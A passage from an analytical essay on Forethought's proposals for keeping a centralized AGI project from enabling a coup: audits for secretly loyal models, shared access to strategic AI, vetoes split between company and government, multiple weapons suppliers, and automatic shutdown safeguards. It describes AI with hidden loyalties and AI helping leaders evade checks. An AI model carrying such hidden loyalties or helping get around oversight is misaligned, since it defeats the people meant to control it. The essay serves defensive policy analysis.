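The project's security would have to restrict even its most senior executives, since they are the people most able to demand an exception. This is unusual because ordinary corporate security protects a company's secrets on behalf of its leaders, and the people who design it usually report to them.

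Outside auditors would check the finished models for secret loyalties. They would need to examine each model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code with its full history of changes. They couldn't rely on the project's own AI to do the audit, since it might have the same loyalty. Forethought proposes giving auditors access to the project's best research AI, but the project would still have made that model. If there were several developers, auditors could use a competitor's model.

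### Sharing access and vetoes

Forethought also proposes reducing the advantage that the leaders get from having the best AI. The public should be able to use an AI that is exceptionally good at political strategy, unless that would be dangerous. In that case, trusted outsiders, including auditors and members of Congress from all major parties, should get the same access as the president and the project's executives. If a president then used the AI to plan a campaign against Congress, the opposition could use it to plan a response.

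A rule giving equal access to the model would also have to cover compute. Otherwise, a president with a thousand times more compute could run far more copies for far longer, a problem Forethought recognizes. Military abilities would be too dangerous to share widely, so several government bodies would oversee how people develop and use them. Hacking abilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use, and then be shared more widely.

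The armed forces should buy AI-controlled weapons from several manufacturers, so that secretly loyal machines from one manufacturer couldn't carry out a coup alone. Those manufacturers should also use AI from several developers, because otherwise a single compromised model could design all the weapons. A fully centralized project would be the only developer, so manufacturers would have no others to choose from. The project could run separate teams with separate models, but they would have the same director.

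If the government does centralize AGI development, Forethought wants it to "coup-proof" the plan. Forethought prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalization, and wants several companies to be able to adapt and sell the project's models. It also wants congressional committees and courts to oversee the project, ideally along with allied governments, whose officials no American president can dismiss.

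Authority inside the project should also be divided among senior officials. A footnote suggests that the legislature might have to approve both appointments to the top posts and removals from them. In the United States, requiring approval for removals would be unconstitutional for executive officials, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1926 that Congress can't make a president get the Senate's consent to fire one.

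Contracts look more promising. Under Forethought's proposal, the company and the government could each veto especially dangerous projects or uses of the AI. Misuse would then need at least one willing person on each side, and neither side could dismiss the other side's people. A president who fired every official on the board, for example, would still need the company's consent.

This pairing covers the main weakness of each kind of board, but only if both sides stay independent. Anthropic's contract limits came close to a veto, and the Pentagon responded by finding another supplier and trying to drive away the company's customers. In a single project the government would have no other supplier, so the company's veto would be stronger, but the government would also have more reason to take over the company. A veto would last longer if the company kept other customers and if a law like the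 one Amodei proposes gave outside evaluators a right to be present.

### Ignoring the rules

In a 2024 Forethought note on a single Western AGI project, Davidson and Hadshar asked what would stop the project from ignoring the checks on it "once it has huge amounts of power". They had not seen a plan that came close to answering this. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which they wrote with Lukas Finnveden in 2025, is partly a reply, though it concedes that a powerful leader might be able to remove many of the safeguards.

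Some safeguards take more than one side to remove. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, for example. People who would lose access or a share in decisions would have a reason to resist. Leaders would also find it harder to justify scrapping a safeguard that takes little of researchers' time, which is a reason to develop efficient ones early.

Forethought also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists. An executive who would never break into a secure system might still misuse an unrestricted AI they already had access to. Rules might therefore prevent most attempts, even if such a person could get around them with a determined effort. This is plausible, since people often give in to temptations they wouldn't have sought out, but nobody has data on coups of this kind.

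A rule mostly helps against a determined leader by forcing the leader to break it openly. Firing five board members or cutting off the opposition's access would alert Congress, the courts, the staff and the army. That warning is very useful while those people can still act on it, but much less so once the project's AI could defeat them or has already replaced many of them.

Safeguards that work automatically would last longer than rules. For example, data centers could shut down unless several independent people keep sending approval, or a second developer's models could inspect the first's. Engineers would have to build the shutdown system before the project had a model that could help its director get around it. Keeping a second developer would mean not fully centralizing AGI development.
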